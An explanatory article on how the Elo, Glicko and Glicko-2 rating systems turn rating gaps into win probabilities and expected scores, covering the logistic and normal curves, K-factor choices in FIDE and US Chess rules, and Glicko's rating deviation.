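# How Elo, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill turn ratings into win probabilities, and how accurate the predictions are

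## Ratings, rating gaps and expected scores

A skill-rating system gives each player or team a number, called a rating, and uses the difference between two opponents' ratings to forecast the result of a game between them. Chess federations adopted such systems in the middle of the twentieth century. The same methods now rank national football teams and tennis players, and match players in online games. The three best-known systems are Elo, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. They differ in how far one result moves a rating and in whether they track how uncertain a rating is, but all three use the same basic model of a game.

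*The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026) describes chess players as having a true strength that changes slowly and that nobody can observe. In each game, a player performs somewhat above or below that strength, and the better performance is expected to win. A rating estimates strength from game results, and the estimate can be rough. Even a 20-point advantage would take hundreds of games to detect reliably, according to *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021). Yet neighbours among the top twenty on the March 2026 list of FIDE, the world chess federation, were less than 20 points apart, according to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026), so nobody can be confident that the list ranks players in order of strength.

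Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no forecast, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same pool of players. Levanzov thinks this causes real problems in chess. Juniors in countries far from the main tournament circuit, such as Kazakhstan and Australia, play mostly one another. When the whole group improves, its members can only exchange the same points, so they arrive at world junior championships underrated. He gives no figures, but the effect follows from the arithmetic whenever the winner gains as many points as the loser loses.

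### From Elo to TrueSkill

Elo is the oldest of the three systems. During the 1950s the United States Chess Federation rated its members with a scheme by the organiser Kenneth Harkness, under which a strong player could lose points despite a perfect score. In 1959 the federation named a committee to revise it, chaired by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, recalled that no rating system then in use drew on the theory of measurement, which was more than a century old, so he built one that did. The federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE in 1970. The statistician Mark Glickman's Glicko (1999) gives each rating a rating deviation, which measures its uncertainty, and his Glicko-2 adds volatility, which measures how erratically a player's strength changes. At Microsoft Research, Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel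 published TrueSkill (2006), which treats skill as a probability distribution and rates individuals from their teams' results. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) classes both Glicko and TrueSkill as refinements of Elo. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, calls the newer systems "seemingly superior", but FIDE has stayed with Elo.

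### Why only the gap counts

To forecast a game, the basic version of each system measures the difference in skill using only the rating gap, one competitor's rating minus the other's. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill also account for how uncertain the ratings are. A player rated 2700 has the same predicted chances against one rated 2600 as a 1300 has against a 1200. This strong assumption rules out a player whose style troubles one particular rival, or three players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Szczecinski calls it the most popular assumption in the field and sets aside models that also use the average strength of the two players.

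The advantage of using one number per player is that a system can forecast a game between two people who have never played each other, provided that a chain of common opponents connects them. A table of every pair's past results would have no entry for them.

To turn a rating gap into a probability, a system needs a curve that gives 50% at a gap of zero, rises steadily with the gap and never quite reaches 100%. Two curves have dominated since the late 1920s, and each comes from a model of what happens when two things are compared.

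### Thurstone's model

The first came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting, or weights, two at a time. The same specimen seems a little better on some occasions than on others, and Thurstone assumed that these impressions follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, around the specimen's typical value. The observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at the time.

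Put players in place of specimens and this becomes a model of a game. Each side's performance on the day varies normally around its strength, and the higher performance wins. Suppose that both sides' performances have the same standard deviation σ and vary independently. The difference between the two performances is then also normal, it centres on the gap between the strengths, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances add. The chance that A beats B is therefore

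$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where R is a rating and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. In chess Elo set σ at 200 points, so σ√2 is about 283. A gap of 160 points is 0.57 of that, and the curve gives the stronger player 71%.

Thurstone recommended assuming equal spreads only for rough work. Elo needed to assume them for every player, and he checked how much error this causes. If one player's performances vary twice as widely as the other's, the spread of the difference between their performances is 1.49 times the average of their two spreads, instead of the 1.41 used in the model. Elo judged that error tolerable.

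Thurstone and Elo also meant different things by "normal". Thurstone spaced the psychological scale so that the impressions would be normally distributed by definition, and said that the scale might have no physical reality. Elo was making a claim about chess players, and reported that extensive investigation had confirmed it. Levanzov, however, reports that later measurements did not fit the normal distribution and favoured the logistic curve, which comes from the other model.

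### The Bradley-Terry model

This one began with chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rank the players in a tournament, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Each player has a positive strength π, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A wins three games in four. So far the forecast depends on a ratio, but logarithms turn ratios into differences. Write λ for the natural logarithm of π, and the same formula becomes

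$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)}}$$

which is the logistic curve, applied to a gap. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Zermelo missed this last step, while Bradley and Terry saw that the logarithms put the players on a linear scale.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the many arguments that lead to the formula. One of the simplest starts from odds. Suppose A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C. If the odds multiply, A is a 9-to-1 favourite against C, or 90%. The Bradley-Terry model is the only one in which odds always multiply this way. Thurstone's model instead adds distances on the bell curve, which gives A 91.1%. Hamilton and colleagues also report that Thurstone's model follows if a performance is the average of a great many small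 influences, because that average tends to a normal distribution, while the Bradley-Terry model follows if a performance is the largest of those influences. A chess result may depend on a player's best idea or on the general quality of their moves, and nobody can tell which by looking at the board.

### The 400-point scale

Chess players don't use λ. They use ratings in the hundreds and thousands, and so the formula needs a scale, a constant that says how many points correspond to given odds. The usual chess version is

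$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

On the Elo curve, a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated player odds of ten to one, or 91%. Another 400 points multiply the odds by ten again, to a hundred to one. A 200-point gap gives odds of √10 to one, about 3.16 to one, or 76%. Mathematicians prefer to write the curve with e, which changes the constant from 400 to 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, about 174. A 174-point gap therefore gives odds of e to one, about 2.7 to one. Szczecinski shows that switching between the two forms doesn't change any forecast.

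Sources disagree on why the Elo formula divides the rating gap by 400. Wise explains it by a wish for round numbers, with 200 points standing for a 75% chance, though the exact gap for 75% is 190.85. The course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Chess Ratings* (2024) suspect the same, which means treating √10 as 3. Elo's book gives a different account. American players already used 200-point classes, and he set one class equal to one standard deviation of performance. His normal curve then gave odds of 3.17 to one at a gap of one class. When he described a logistic alternative, he chose √10 per class because it was so close to 3.17. A factor of √10 per 200 points is a factor of 10 per 400, so the 400 is there to make the logistic curve agree with the normal one.

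### How close the two curves are

The logistic and normal curves agree well only after one is rescaled to match the other. The scaling factor is the standard deviation of the normal curve (σ√2 in Thurstone's formula) divided by the logistic curve's scale of 174 points. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning a game without draws under the logistic curve and under normal curves with three common choices of this factor.

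| Rating gap | Logistic | Normal, factor 1.6 | Normal, factor 1.7 | Normal, factor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.4% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| 300 | 84.9% | 86.0% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92.5% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| 600 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Each factor comes from a different criterion for matching the two curves. Szczecinski gets 1.6 by giving the curves the same slope at a gap of zero, and 1.8 by giving the two distributions the same variance. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, traces 1.702 to minimizing the largest vertical distance between the curves. Cook (2010), in *Normal approximation to logistic distribution*, puts that distance at about 0.017 for a factor of 1.6 and 0.022 for 1.8. He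 concludes that 1.6 is about the best choice by this measure too, but this is a mistake, because a factor of 1.7 keeps the distance below 0.01. Elo's own pair of curves, with scales of 283 and 174 points, has a factor of 1.63.

No single factor converts one curve to the other everywhere, because they have different shapes. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, calculated the ratio that would make them match exactly at each win probability. It is 1.6 near the centre, 1.70 where the chance of winning is 88%, and 1.80 at 96%. The logistic curve has fatter tails, so it gives heavy underdogs a better chance. At a gap of 800 points it gives them one win in a hundred, compared with one in five hundred on the normal curve with factor 1.6. In Elo's printed tables, the favourite's expected score reaches 99% at a gap of 620 points on the normal curve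 and 727 on the logistic.

The choice between the logistic and normal curves hardly matters for most games. Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data. Even at a gap of 400 points, where the 1.6 column is furthest from the logistic, telling 90.9% from 92.5% with any confidence would take more than a thousand games between such opponents. Designers have chosen between the curves more for convenience than because of evidence. Glicko-2 and most current versions of Elo use the logistic curve, and TrueSkill uses the normal.

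### Expected score and win probability

The chess formula above has E on its left side, where the Bradley-Terry formula had a probability of winning. Chess has draws, and a draw counts half a point. What the formula forecasts is the expected score, the average result with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

$$\text{expected score} = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{draw})$$

In a game that always produces a winner, the expected score is the win probability. In chess the two differ because games can be drawn. A player rated 70 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.60, but that could mean winning 50% of such games, drawing 20% and losing 30%, or winning 30%, drawing 60% and losing 10%. The rating gap alone therefore doesn't determine the win probability. The fair odds for a bet on the stronger player to win would be even in the first case and 7 to 3 against in the second.

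Expected scores are often confused with win probabilities. Levanzov explains that Elo made no attempt to predict wins and draws separately, but a few paragraphs later presents the formula as the probability that one player will beat the other. The University at Buffalo notes use the phrase "points expectation" to avoid this confusion. Szczecinski observes that the FIDE and FIFA rules use an expected score without stating any model of how often each result occurs. A system can still update its ratings this way, since it needs only the difference between a player's actual and expected scores. To give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, it needs a further assumption about draws.

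Those separate chances matter when a forecast is scored, because the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. If the player wins, the penalty is 0.69 for a forecast that gave the win a 50% chance and 1.20 for one that gave it 30%.

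## Elo: the expected-score formula and the K-factor

An Elo system forecasts a game from the rating gap and then uses the result to correct both players' ratings:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}} \qquad\qquad R' = R + K(S - E)$$

E is the expected score and S is the player's actual score. R is the rating before the game and R′ the rating after it. K, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far a surprising result moves a rating.

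A player rated 1700 has an expected score of 0.760 against one rated 1500. With K = 20, the favourite gains 20 × (1 − 0.760) = 4.8 points for a win, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. If the opponent has the same K, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A favourite who scores 76% against such opponents keeps the same rating on average, because 76 wins at 4.8 points cancel 24 defeats at 15.2. One who scores 80% climbs until the gap reaches about 241 points, where the expected score is 0.80.

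Elo thought the logic of his rating update was evident without algebra, since players who beat their expected score gain points and players who fall short lose them. Much later, statisticians used algebra to give the update a precise meaning.

### The update as a gradient step

The logarithmic penalty (log penalty) on a forecast in a game without draws is −ln E after a win and −ln(1 − E) after a loss. How would the penalty have changed if the player's rating had been one point higher?

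Write the logistic curve with e, so that its scale s is 174 points. One extra point of rating then raises E by about E(1 − E)/s, and the chain rule gives the slope of the penalty:

$$\text{after a win: } -\frac{1-E}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{after a loss: } +\frac{E}{s}$$

Since S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the slope of the penalty is −(S − E)/s in both cases. To reduce the penalty, Elo's update moves the rating against this slope by an amount proportional to S − E, and K sets the size of the step. The same expression holds for a draw if the penalty counts it as half a win and half a loss.

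In the example above, if the 1700 player loses, the penalty is 1.43. The update moves 15.2 points from the loser to the winner, which narrows the gap to about 170. If the two players met again with the same result, the penalty would be 1.30.

Statisticians call this a stochastic gradient step. "Gradient" refers to the slope, and "stochastic" means that each step uses one randomly arriving game instead of the whole record. A more thorough method uses all the games to find the ratings that minimize the total penalty, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Elo's method approximates that estimate using only the two current ratings and the latest result, which mattered a good deal when clerks did the sums by hand.

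### Why the match is exact only for the logistic curve

Now replace the logistic curve with any other rising curve P(z), where z is the rating gap and P′ is the curve's slope. After a win the log penalty falls at the rate P′/P as the rating rises, and after a loss it grows at the rate P′/(1 − P). The step that reduces the penalty is therefore proportional to

$$(S - P)\times\frac{P'}{P(1-P)}$$

Elo's update multiplies S − E by the same K whatever the rating gap, so the two agree only if the fraction on the right is constant. Solving that condition as a differential equation gives a curve on which the log-odds rise linearly with the gap, and Szczecinski proves that only the logistic curve does this.

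Elo's own system used the normal curve, for which the fraction isn't constant. With his spread of 283 points, it is 7% larger at a gap of 200 than at a gap of zero, and 27% larger at a gap of 400. The normal curve has thin tails, so a big upset is stronger evidence that the ratings are wrong and should change them more than a constant K does. Szczecinski doesn't think this matters much in practice, because correcting ratings one game at a time is an approximation anyway.

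FIDE's current regulations still use a table of Elo's normal curve, rounded to two decimals, while US Chess, the American federation, uses the logistic formula.

### K as a trade-off between speed and noise

Elo described K as the weight on recent results, with a high K favouring the latest event and a low K favouring earlier results. K also affects how quickly a wrong rating is corrected. If a player is 100 points stronger than their rating and plays opponents with that same rating, the system expects a score of 0.50 but the player averages 0.64. With K = 20, the rating at first rises by an average of 2.8 points a game.

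Near a gap of zero the logistic curve has a slope of 1/(4s). An error of d points in the rating therefore makes a difference of about d/(4s) in the score, and each game removes a fraction K/(4s) of the error. The error fades exponentially, with a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{4s}{K}\ \text{games}$$

After τ games about 37% of the original error remains, and after 3τ games about 5%.

But results also contain luck. In an even game without draws the score is either 1 or 0, so the rating moves K/2 points up or down even when it was exactly right. Each game adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating, while the pull back toward true strength removes a fraction K/(2s) of the variance already there. The two balance when

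$$\text{variance} = \frac{K^2/4}{K/(2s)} = \frac{sK}{2}$$

Szczecinski gives both formulas. For K-factors in use in chess, with s = 174, they come out as follows.

| K | Time constant τ (games) | Games to remove 95% of an error | Noise in one rating (points) | Noise in the gap between two ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 209 | 29 | 42 |
| 20 | 35 | 104 | 42 | 59 |
| 40 | 17 | 52 | 59 | 83 |

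"Noise" here is the standard deviation of a rating around the player's true strength, once early errors have faded and if that strength stays fixed. The variance times the time constant is 2s², which doesn't depend on K. Lowering K therefore makes the rating steadier but slower to adjust, reducing the variance by the same factor that it increases the time constant, so changing K can't improve both.

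Szczecinski checked the formulas by simulating 30 players with known strengths 200 times. With an average K of 20, the formula predicts a variance of 1,740, and the simulations gave about 1,762. With K = 60, it predicts 5,220, and the simulations gave about 5,807, so the formula somewhat understates the variance when K is large.

He also draws a rule of thumb from the last column. If one player's rating exceeds another's by the noise in the gap, the higher-rated player has about an 84% chance of being the stronger one. With half that lead, the chance is 69%. When K = 20, an 84% chance requires a lead of 59 points. (Szczecinski prints 90, but his formula gives 59.) The noise also makes forecasts from the raw gap somewhat too extreme, which a larger scale can correct.

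The best K depends on how fast a player's real strength changes. A high K suits a 12-year-old who improves every month, but it mostly makes ratings less accurate for a 40-year-old grandmaster whose strength barely changes from year to year. In Elo's day FIDE used 10, because its events were long and its players' strength was stable. The United States federation used 32, because more than 80% of its tournaments were weekend events of six rounds or fewer and its members varied widely. Outside chess, FIFA varies K with the importance of the match, and the world volleyball federation varies it with the number of matches a team has played. Modellers of American football choose a K to suit its short season.

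### FIDE's K-factors

The regulations that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, and has amended since, have three values of K:

- K = 40 for players new to the list, until they have completed events with at least 30 games, and for juniors until the end of the year in which they turn 18, as long as their rating stays under 2300.
- K = 20 for other players whose rating has never reached 2400.
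- K = 10 for players whose published rating has reached 2400, permanently, even if it later falls.

By the formulas above, a junior's rating sheds half of any error in about 12 games, and a grandmaster's takes about 48.

Because each player has their own K, one player can gain more points from a game than the other loses. If a junior with K = 40 beats an equally rated grandmaster with K = 10, the junior gains 20 points and the grandmaster loses 5, so the game adds 15 points to the pool. *Report about K factor*, by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, found that these differences did not inflate FIDE's ratings between 2001 and 2008, when the K values were 25, 15 and 10. Newcomers with K = 25 scored worse than forecast and lost more points than their opponents gained, so the pool shrank slightly. Sonas attributed the inflation to newcomers' first ratings instead. He estimated that those who entered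 at 2000 or above were overrated by about 60 points on average, and that the players they faced then gained these excess points.

FIDE also limits K for very active players. It publishes ratings monthly and forecasts all of a month's games from the rating at the start, so a player who has improved keeps gaining points at the full rate all month. With K = 40, a junior rated 2200 who plays at the strength of a 2300 in 36 games against 2200-rated opponents would gain about 200 points and finish the month 100 points too high. To prevent this, FIDE requires K times the number of games to stay at or below 700. The junior's K drops to 19, the gain is about 96 points, and the new rating is almost exactly right. FIDE doesn't explain the figure of 700 in its regulations, but it is close to 4s, which is 696. The algebra above shows that a batch of games starts to over-correct, on average, when K times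 the number of games passes 4s.

### The 400-point rule

When opponents' ratings are more than 400 points apart, FIDE's rules have usually treated the gap as exactly 400. Elo's book describes a similar early rule from the American federation, which simplified hand calculation by replacing his curve with a straight line and counting any gap above 350 as 350. Elo admitted that this shortcut biased the ratings but thought it tolerable.

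At a gap of 400 points, FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92, so under the 400-point rule a grandmaster with K = 10 earned at least 0.8 points for beating anyone. In September 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won 11 games out of 11 against opponents rated no higher than 2250, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), and gained nine points. Although he was playing to reach the 40 games he needed to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which picks the challenger for the world title, the episode prompted FIDE to change the rule.

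Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the actual rating gap in every game for players rated 2650 or more, a change it said affected about 70 grandmasters. The 400-point limit still applies to everyone else. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 playing a 1900. The 750-point gap is beyond the end of the table, where the expected score is 1.00, so the grandmaster gains nothing for a win and loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a loss. The limit still applies to the 1900 player, whose expected score is 0.08, so the two expected scores add up to 1.08. If the 1900 player has K = 20, a loss takes 1.6 points off their rating, and the grandmaster gains none.

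This was the fourth version of the rule in about four years. According to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, the limit applied without restriction until the end of 2021, only once per player per tournament from January 2022 to February 2024, and without restriction again until September 2025.

### US Chess: K from the number of games

US Chess once chose K from 32, 24 and 16 according to the player's rating alone. Its present formula, in the specification by Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, is

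$$K = \frac{800}{N' + m}$$

Here m is the number of games the player completed in the event and N′ is the "effective" number of games behind the existing rating. N′ is never more than the number actually played, and it has a ceiling that rises with the rating:

$$N^* = \frac{50}{\sqrt{0.662 + 0.00000739\,(2569 - R)^2}}$$

Above a rating of 2355, the ceiling on N′ is 50. A player rated 1700 who has played 30 games gets an N′ of 20, and a 1200 can never have more than about 13. The ceiling is lower for weaker players because their strength changes faster, which makes their old games less informative. In a four-round event, the 1700 player has K = 33.3 and gains 8.0 points for beating a 1500, compared with 4.8 under FIDE's K of 20. A master with N′ = 50 has K = 14.8 in the same event.

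The 800 comes from treating the new rating as a weighted average. Suppose that the old rating is worth N′ games and the new event is worth m. Estimate the player's performance in the event with a straight line instead of a curve, so that the expected score is 0.5 plus the gap divided by 800. The average then works out as

$$\frac{N'R + m R_{\text{event}}}{N' + m} = R + \frac{800}{N' + m}\,(S - E)$$

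where S and E are totals for the event. This has the form of Elo's update, with K in plain view. It also translates any fixed K into an amount of history: K = 32 corresponds to an average over 25 games, K = 20 to one over 40, and K = 10 to one over 80. US Chess keeps the 800 but computes E from the logistic curve.

For players with eight or fewer games, a separate formula finds the rating at which their total expected score would equal their actual score. The federation also calculates every event twice, and the second time it uses opponents' ratings from the first calculation, so a player loses fewer points to a fast-improving child. In most events of three or more rounds, a player whose ordinary gain exceeds ten times the square root of the number of rounds (counting three rounds as four) also gets the excess as a bonus. If the 1700 player beat four opponents rated 1700, the ordinary gain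 would be 66.7 points and the bonus another 46.7. The bonus adds new points to the pool because it isn't deducted from opponents.

In faster games that count toward both the regular and the quick ratings, K for the regular rating starts to shrink for players rated 2200 and is a quarter of its normal size from 2500 upward.

The effective number of games is a rough measure of how reliable a rating is. It doesn't account for a long absence, for instance, whereas the Glicko systems directly track the uncertainty in each player's rating.

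### The dispute over K = 24

In 2002 FIDE's K for players who had reached 2400 was 10, as it is now. In *The Sonas Rating Formula* (2002), Sonas argued that it should be 24. Using about 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001, he recalculated everyone's ratings with different values of K and checked how well each set predicted later results. Accuracy peaked at 24. Lower values reacted too slowly and higher ones overreacted to a player's last few events, but even K = 40 did better than 10. By the formulas above, going from 10 to 24 shortens the time constant from 70 games to 29 and raises the noise from 29 points to 46, so he was claiming that the faster response improved predictions much more than the added noise hurt them.

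Sonas combined this K with other changes. He replaced Elo's curve with a straight line that included an allowance for the white pieces, counted rapid and blitz games at reduced weight, and recalculated ratings every month. To compare this package with FIDE's formula, he took the difference between each player's total predicted score and actual score for each month. In April 2000, for example, the Chinese player Bu Xiangzhi scored 12.5 points in 18 games, when FIDE's formula had predicted 10.25 and Sonas's 11.75. Summed over all players, Sonas's package had the smaller error in all 60 months from January 1997 to December 2001. However, he had tuned it on games from the same years, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new games would be.

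In 2009, FIDE was about to double K to 20 for its top players and raise it to 30 for players who had never reached 2400. In *Nunn on the K-factor*, the English grandmaster John Nunn (2009) objected that there was no proof this would make ratings more accurate. He wrote that a player's form varies a lot between tournaments, and that a higher K gives more weight to the latest one, including any luck in it. He also worried about cheating, because places in top events depended on ratings. Some players had already bought games or invented whole tournaments, and a higher K would let them benefit from fewer fixed results.

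Sonas replied in ChessBase's *Rating debate* (2009) that the proof was in his 2002 article. He conceded that he hadn't used FIDE's official data, and that a fair test would use only games played after both formulas had been published. In the same exchange Hans Arild Runde, who ran a live rating list, suggested that the two men wanted different things from a rating. A fast-moving rating may predict the next tournament better because it reflects current form, but still be a worse measure of the player's overall strength.

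Nunn (2009), in *Rating and K-factor*, replied that he had read the article and that it was beside the point, because Sonas had tested a different system and FIDE proposed only to change K in the old one. This is a fair criticism of the 60-month comparison, which changed several things at once. It applies less to Sonas's separate test of different K values, although he didn't specify which expected-score formula he used there. The straight-line formula can't account for much of the difference. Elo noted that his curve is nearly straight for rating gaps of up to 300 points, and most games fall within that range.

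Sonas then changed his mind after getting the official data. FIDE called a meeting in Athens that June, which both men attended. Sonas (2009), in *Ratings Summit in Athens*, reported that after simulating the full list from 1999 to 2009 he thought doubling K "could quite likely be a very poor move". His earlier study had looked for a single best K for everyone, but FIDE used three values, and most players were already on 15. That study had also covered fewer games and lacked a proper way to add new players. The meeting sent the increase back to committee, and FIDE's board agreed.

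Four years later, FIDE had a program, written by Sonas, that recalculated every rating since 2008 under any proposed rules. FIDE's *Summary Report of QC Council Meeting* (2013) concluded from it that raising K above 10 for top players would make their ratings less accurate. A higher K did improve accuracy for everyone else, so FIDE raised K from 15 to 20 and from 30 to 40. Nunn's position on K for top players prevailed because of simulations by Sonas, his opponent, but Sonas had been right that most players' ratings moved too slowly.

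Predictions aren't very sensitive to the choice of K, though. Values of 18 and 36 did slightly better in the 2013 simulations than the ones FIDE adopted, but FIDE chose round numbers to keep hand calculation simple. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested several schedules on 4.6 million online games of Ludo, a dice game. One lowered K from 100 to 25 as players gained experience, another lowered it from 30 to 8, and a third kept it at 30. All the settings scored between 0.548 and 0.554 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and was used to measure how well the ratings picked the winner. The F1 score depends only on the picks, so it could miss differences in the quality of the probabilities, and Ludo's dice leave less skill to measure than chess does. Four of the settings did about equally well, and Maitra and colleagues chose among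 them at random.

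## Glicko and Glicko-2: rating deviation and volatility

Using the same K for thousands of players treats their ratings as equally precise, even though one rating may be based on 2,000 recent games and another on a dozen played ten years ago. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called this Elo's "fundamental weakness". He added that Elo ratings never settle, however much evidence accumulates. On some chess servers then, a couple of hours' play could change a rating enormously through luck alone.

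*Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* quotes an example from Glickman in which two players are both rated 1700. Under the US Chess Federation's Elo rules at the time, the winner of their game gained 16 points and the loser lost 16. But suppose the winner has just returned after many years away, while the loser plays every weekend. The winner's old rating is unreliable, so it should rise by much more than 16. The loser's rating is based on many games, and losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence against it, so it should fall by much less than 16.

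Glickman's Glicko system gives each rating a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the player's true strength around the rating, estimated from the results so far. The true strength should lie within two RDs of the rating about 95% of the time, so a player rated 1850 with an RD of 50 is probably between 1750 and 1950.

A new player starts at 1500 with an RD of 350, according to Glickman's instructions as Needham (2013) quotes them. Two RDs either way then run from 800 to 2200, which hardly narrows things down. Games shrink the RD, and time away from play makes it grow:

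$$RD_{\text{new}} = \min\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2 t},\ 350\right)$$

Here t is the number of rating periods since the player last competed. A rating period is a span of time whose games the system processes together. The constant c sets how fast RD grows while a player is inactive. If an administrator thinks that an RD of 50 should take 100 idle periods to return to 350, c must be about 35. The RD is then 61 after one idle period and 120 after ten. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025) sets lower limits for correspondence chess, with unrated players starting at an RD of 250 and growth from inactivity stopping at 120.

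### Forecasting from two uncertain ratings

Uncertainty about either player's strength should pull a forecast toward 50%. If a 200-point favourite faces an opponent whose true strength may be anywhere from 1100 to 1900, the favourite's win probability would fall more if the opponent were much stronger than their rating than it would rise if they were much weaker, because the favourite was already likely to win.

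Glicko's forecast is the Elo forecast with a smaller gap. It multiplies the gap by a factor g, which is 1 when both ratings are exact and falls as they become less certain:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD)\,\times\,\text{gap}/400}} \qquad g(RD) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2RD^2/\pi^2}}$$

where q = ln(10)/400, about 0.00576, and the RD inside g combines both players' deviations:

$$RD = \sqrt{RD_1^2 + RD_2^2}$$

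The factor g comes from adding variances. On a logistic curve with scale s (174 points, or 1/q), the difference between two performances has variance π²s²/3. Uncertainty about the two players' strengths adds RD₁² + RD₂². Glicko keeps the logistic shape but widens the scale to s/g, so that the curve's variance equals the total.

Take a player rated 1700 with an RD of 50 against one rated 1500 with an RD of 200. The combined RD is 206, g is 0.837, and the 200-point gap counts as only 167. The expected score is 0.724, compared with 0.760 under Elo. The same 200-point gap gives quite different forecasts for other pairs:

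| RDs of the two players | g | Expected score of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Both exact (Elo) | 1.000 | 0.760 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.976 | 0.755 |
| 50 and 200 | 0.837 | 0.724 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.744 | 0.702 |
| 350 and 350 | 0.537 | 0.650 |

For two regular players, the correction is half a percentage point, so Glicko's forecasts differ from Elo's mainly in games involving newcomers or returning players.

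Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* describes the formula as an approximation that simulations had shown to be reasonably accurate. It slightly overestimates the favourite's chances. In the example it gives 0.724, but numerically averaging the logistic curve over the strengths the two players might have gives 0.712. For forecasts further ahead, Glickman also increased every RD for each month without results. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) points out that Glicko and Glicko-2, like Elo, do not model the chance of a draw.

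### Updating a rating and its RD

After the games of a rating period, Glicko computes a new RD, written RD′, and then a new rating:

$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2\sum_j g_j^2 E_j(1-E_j) \qquad\qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2\sum_j g_j\,(S_j - E_j)$$

The sums run over the player's games, and g and E have the same form as in the forecast, except that g uses only the opponent's RD.

In the rating update, g uses the opponent's RD but not the player's own. The update calculates how likely the result would have been if the player's strength were 1600, 1650, 1700 and so on. Each calculation treats the player's strength as known, so only the opponent's strength is uncertain. The player's own uncertainty enters separately, through RD′ in front of the sum, and including it in g as well would count it twice. A forecast treats neither strength as known, so it has to average over both.

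If the update's E is used as a forecast, the two players' expected scores don't add up to 1. In the example above, they are 0.726 for the 1700 player and 0.243 for the 1500 player, a total of 0.969. Programmers can easily make this mistake. The function `expectedScore` in RSTT, a Python library for rankings, uses only the opponent's RD because it is meant for the update. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), which compares several systems' forecasts, correctly uses both RDs for Glicko.

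Glicko's rating formula replaces Elo's K with q × RD′² × g. Against an opponent whose rating is well established, an RD′ of 42 is equivalent to K = 10, 59 to K = 20, and 83 to K = 40. The equivalent K is therefore large for players whose strength is uncertain and shrinks automatically as they play more games.

In Glickman's example of two players rated 1700, if the returning winner has an RD of 350 and the loser, who plays every weekend, has an RD of 50, the winner gains 175 points and the loser drops 4.8. The winner's RD falls to 248 after this one game, while the loser's falls only to 49.8. The game adds about 170 points to the pool, whereas an Elo game with a single K adds none. *An Augmented Rating System for Test cricket* (2026), which adapts Glicko to national cricket teams, calls this damping the central feature of the system: established teams' ratings move little, and beating an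 opponent of uncertain strength earns little credit.

The term E(1 − E) in the first formula measures how informative a game is. It is largest in an even game and only a third as large at a gap of 400 points, where the favourite was already very likely to win. Ten even games against opponents with exactly known ratings reduce a newcomer's RD to 105, thirty reduce it to 62, and a hundred reduce it to 35.

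Glicko's update is an approximation. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) compares it with a method that uses both players' variances to set the step size. Glicko accounts for the opponent's variance only through g, and its steps are always larger. The difference becomes small when both players have small RDs.

### What volatility adds

Glicko increases every player's RD by the same amount each period. Glickman (2001) objected in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* that models with a fixed variance cannot account for sudden changes in ability. A child who starts working with a good coach may improve more in three months than in the previous two years. After those two steady years the child has a small RD, so the rating changes too slowly to keep up with the improvement.

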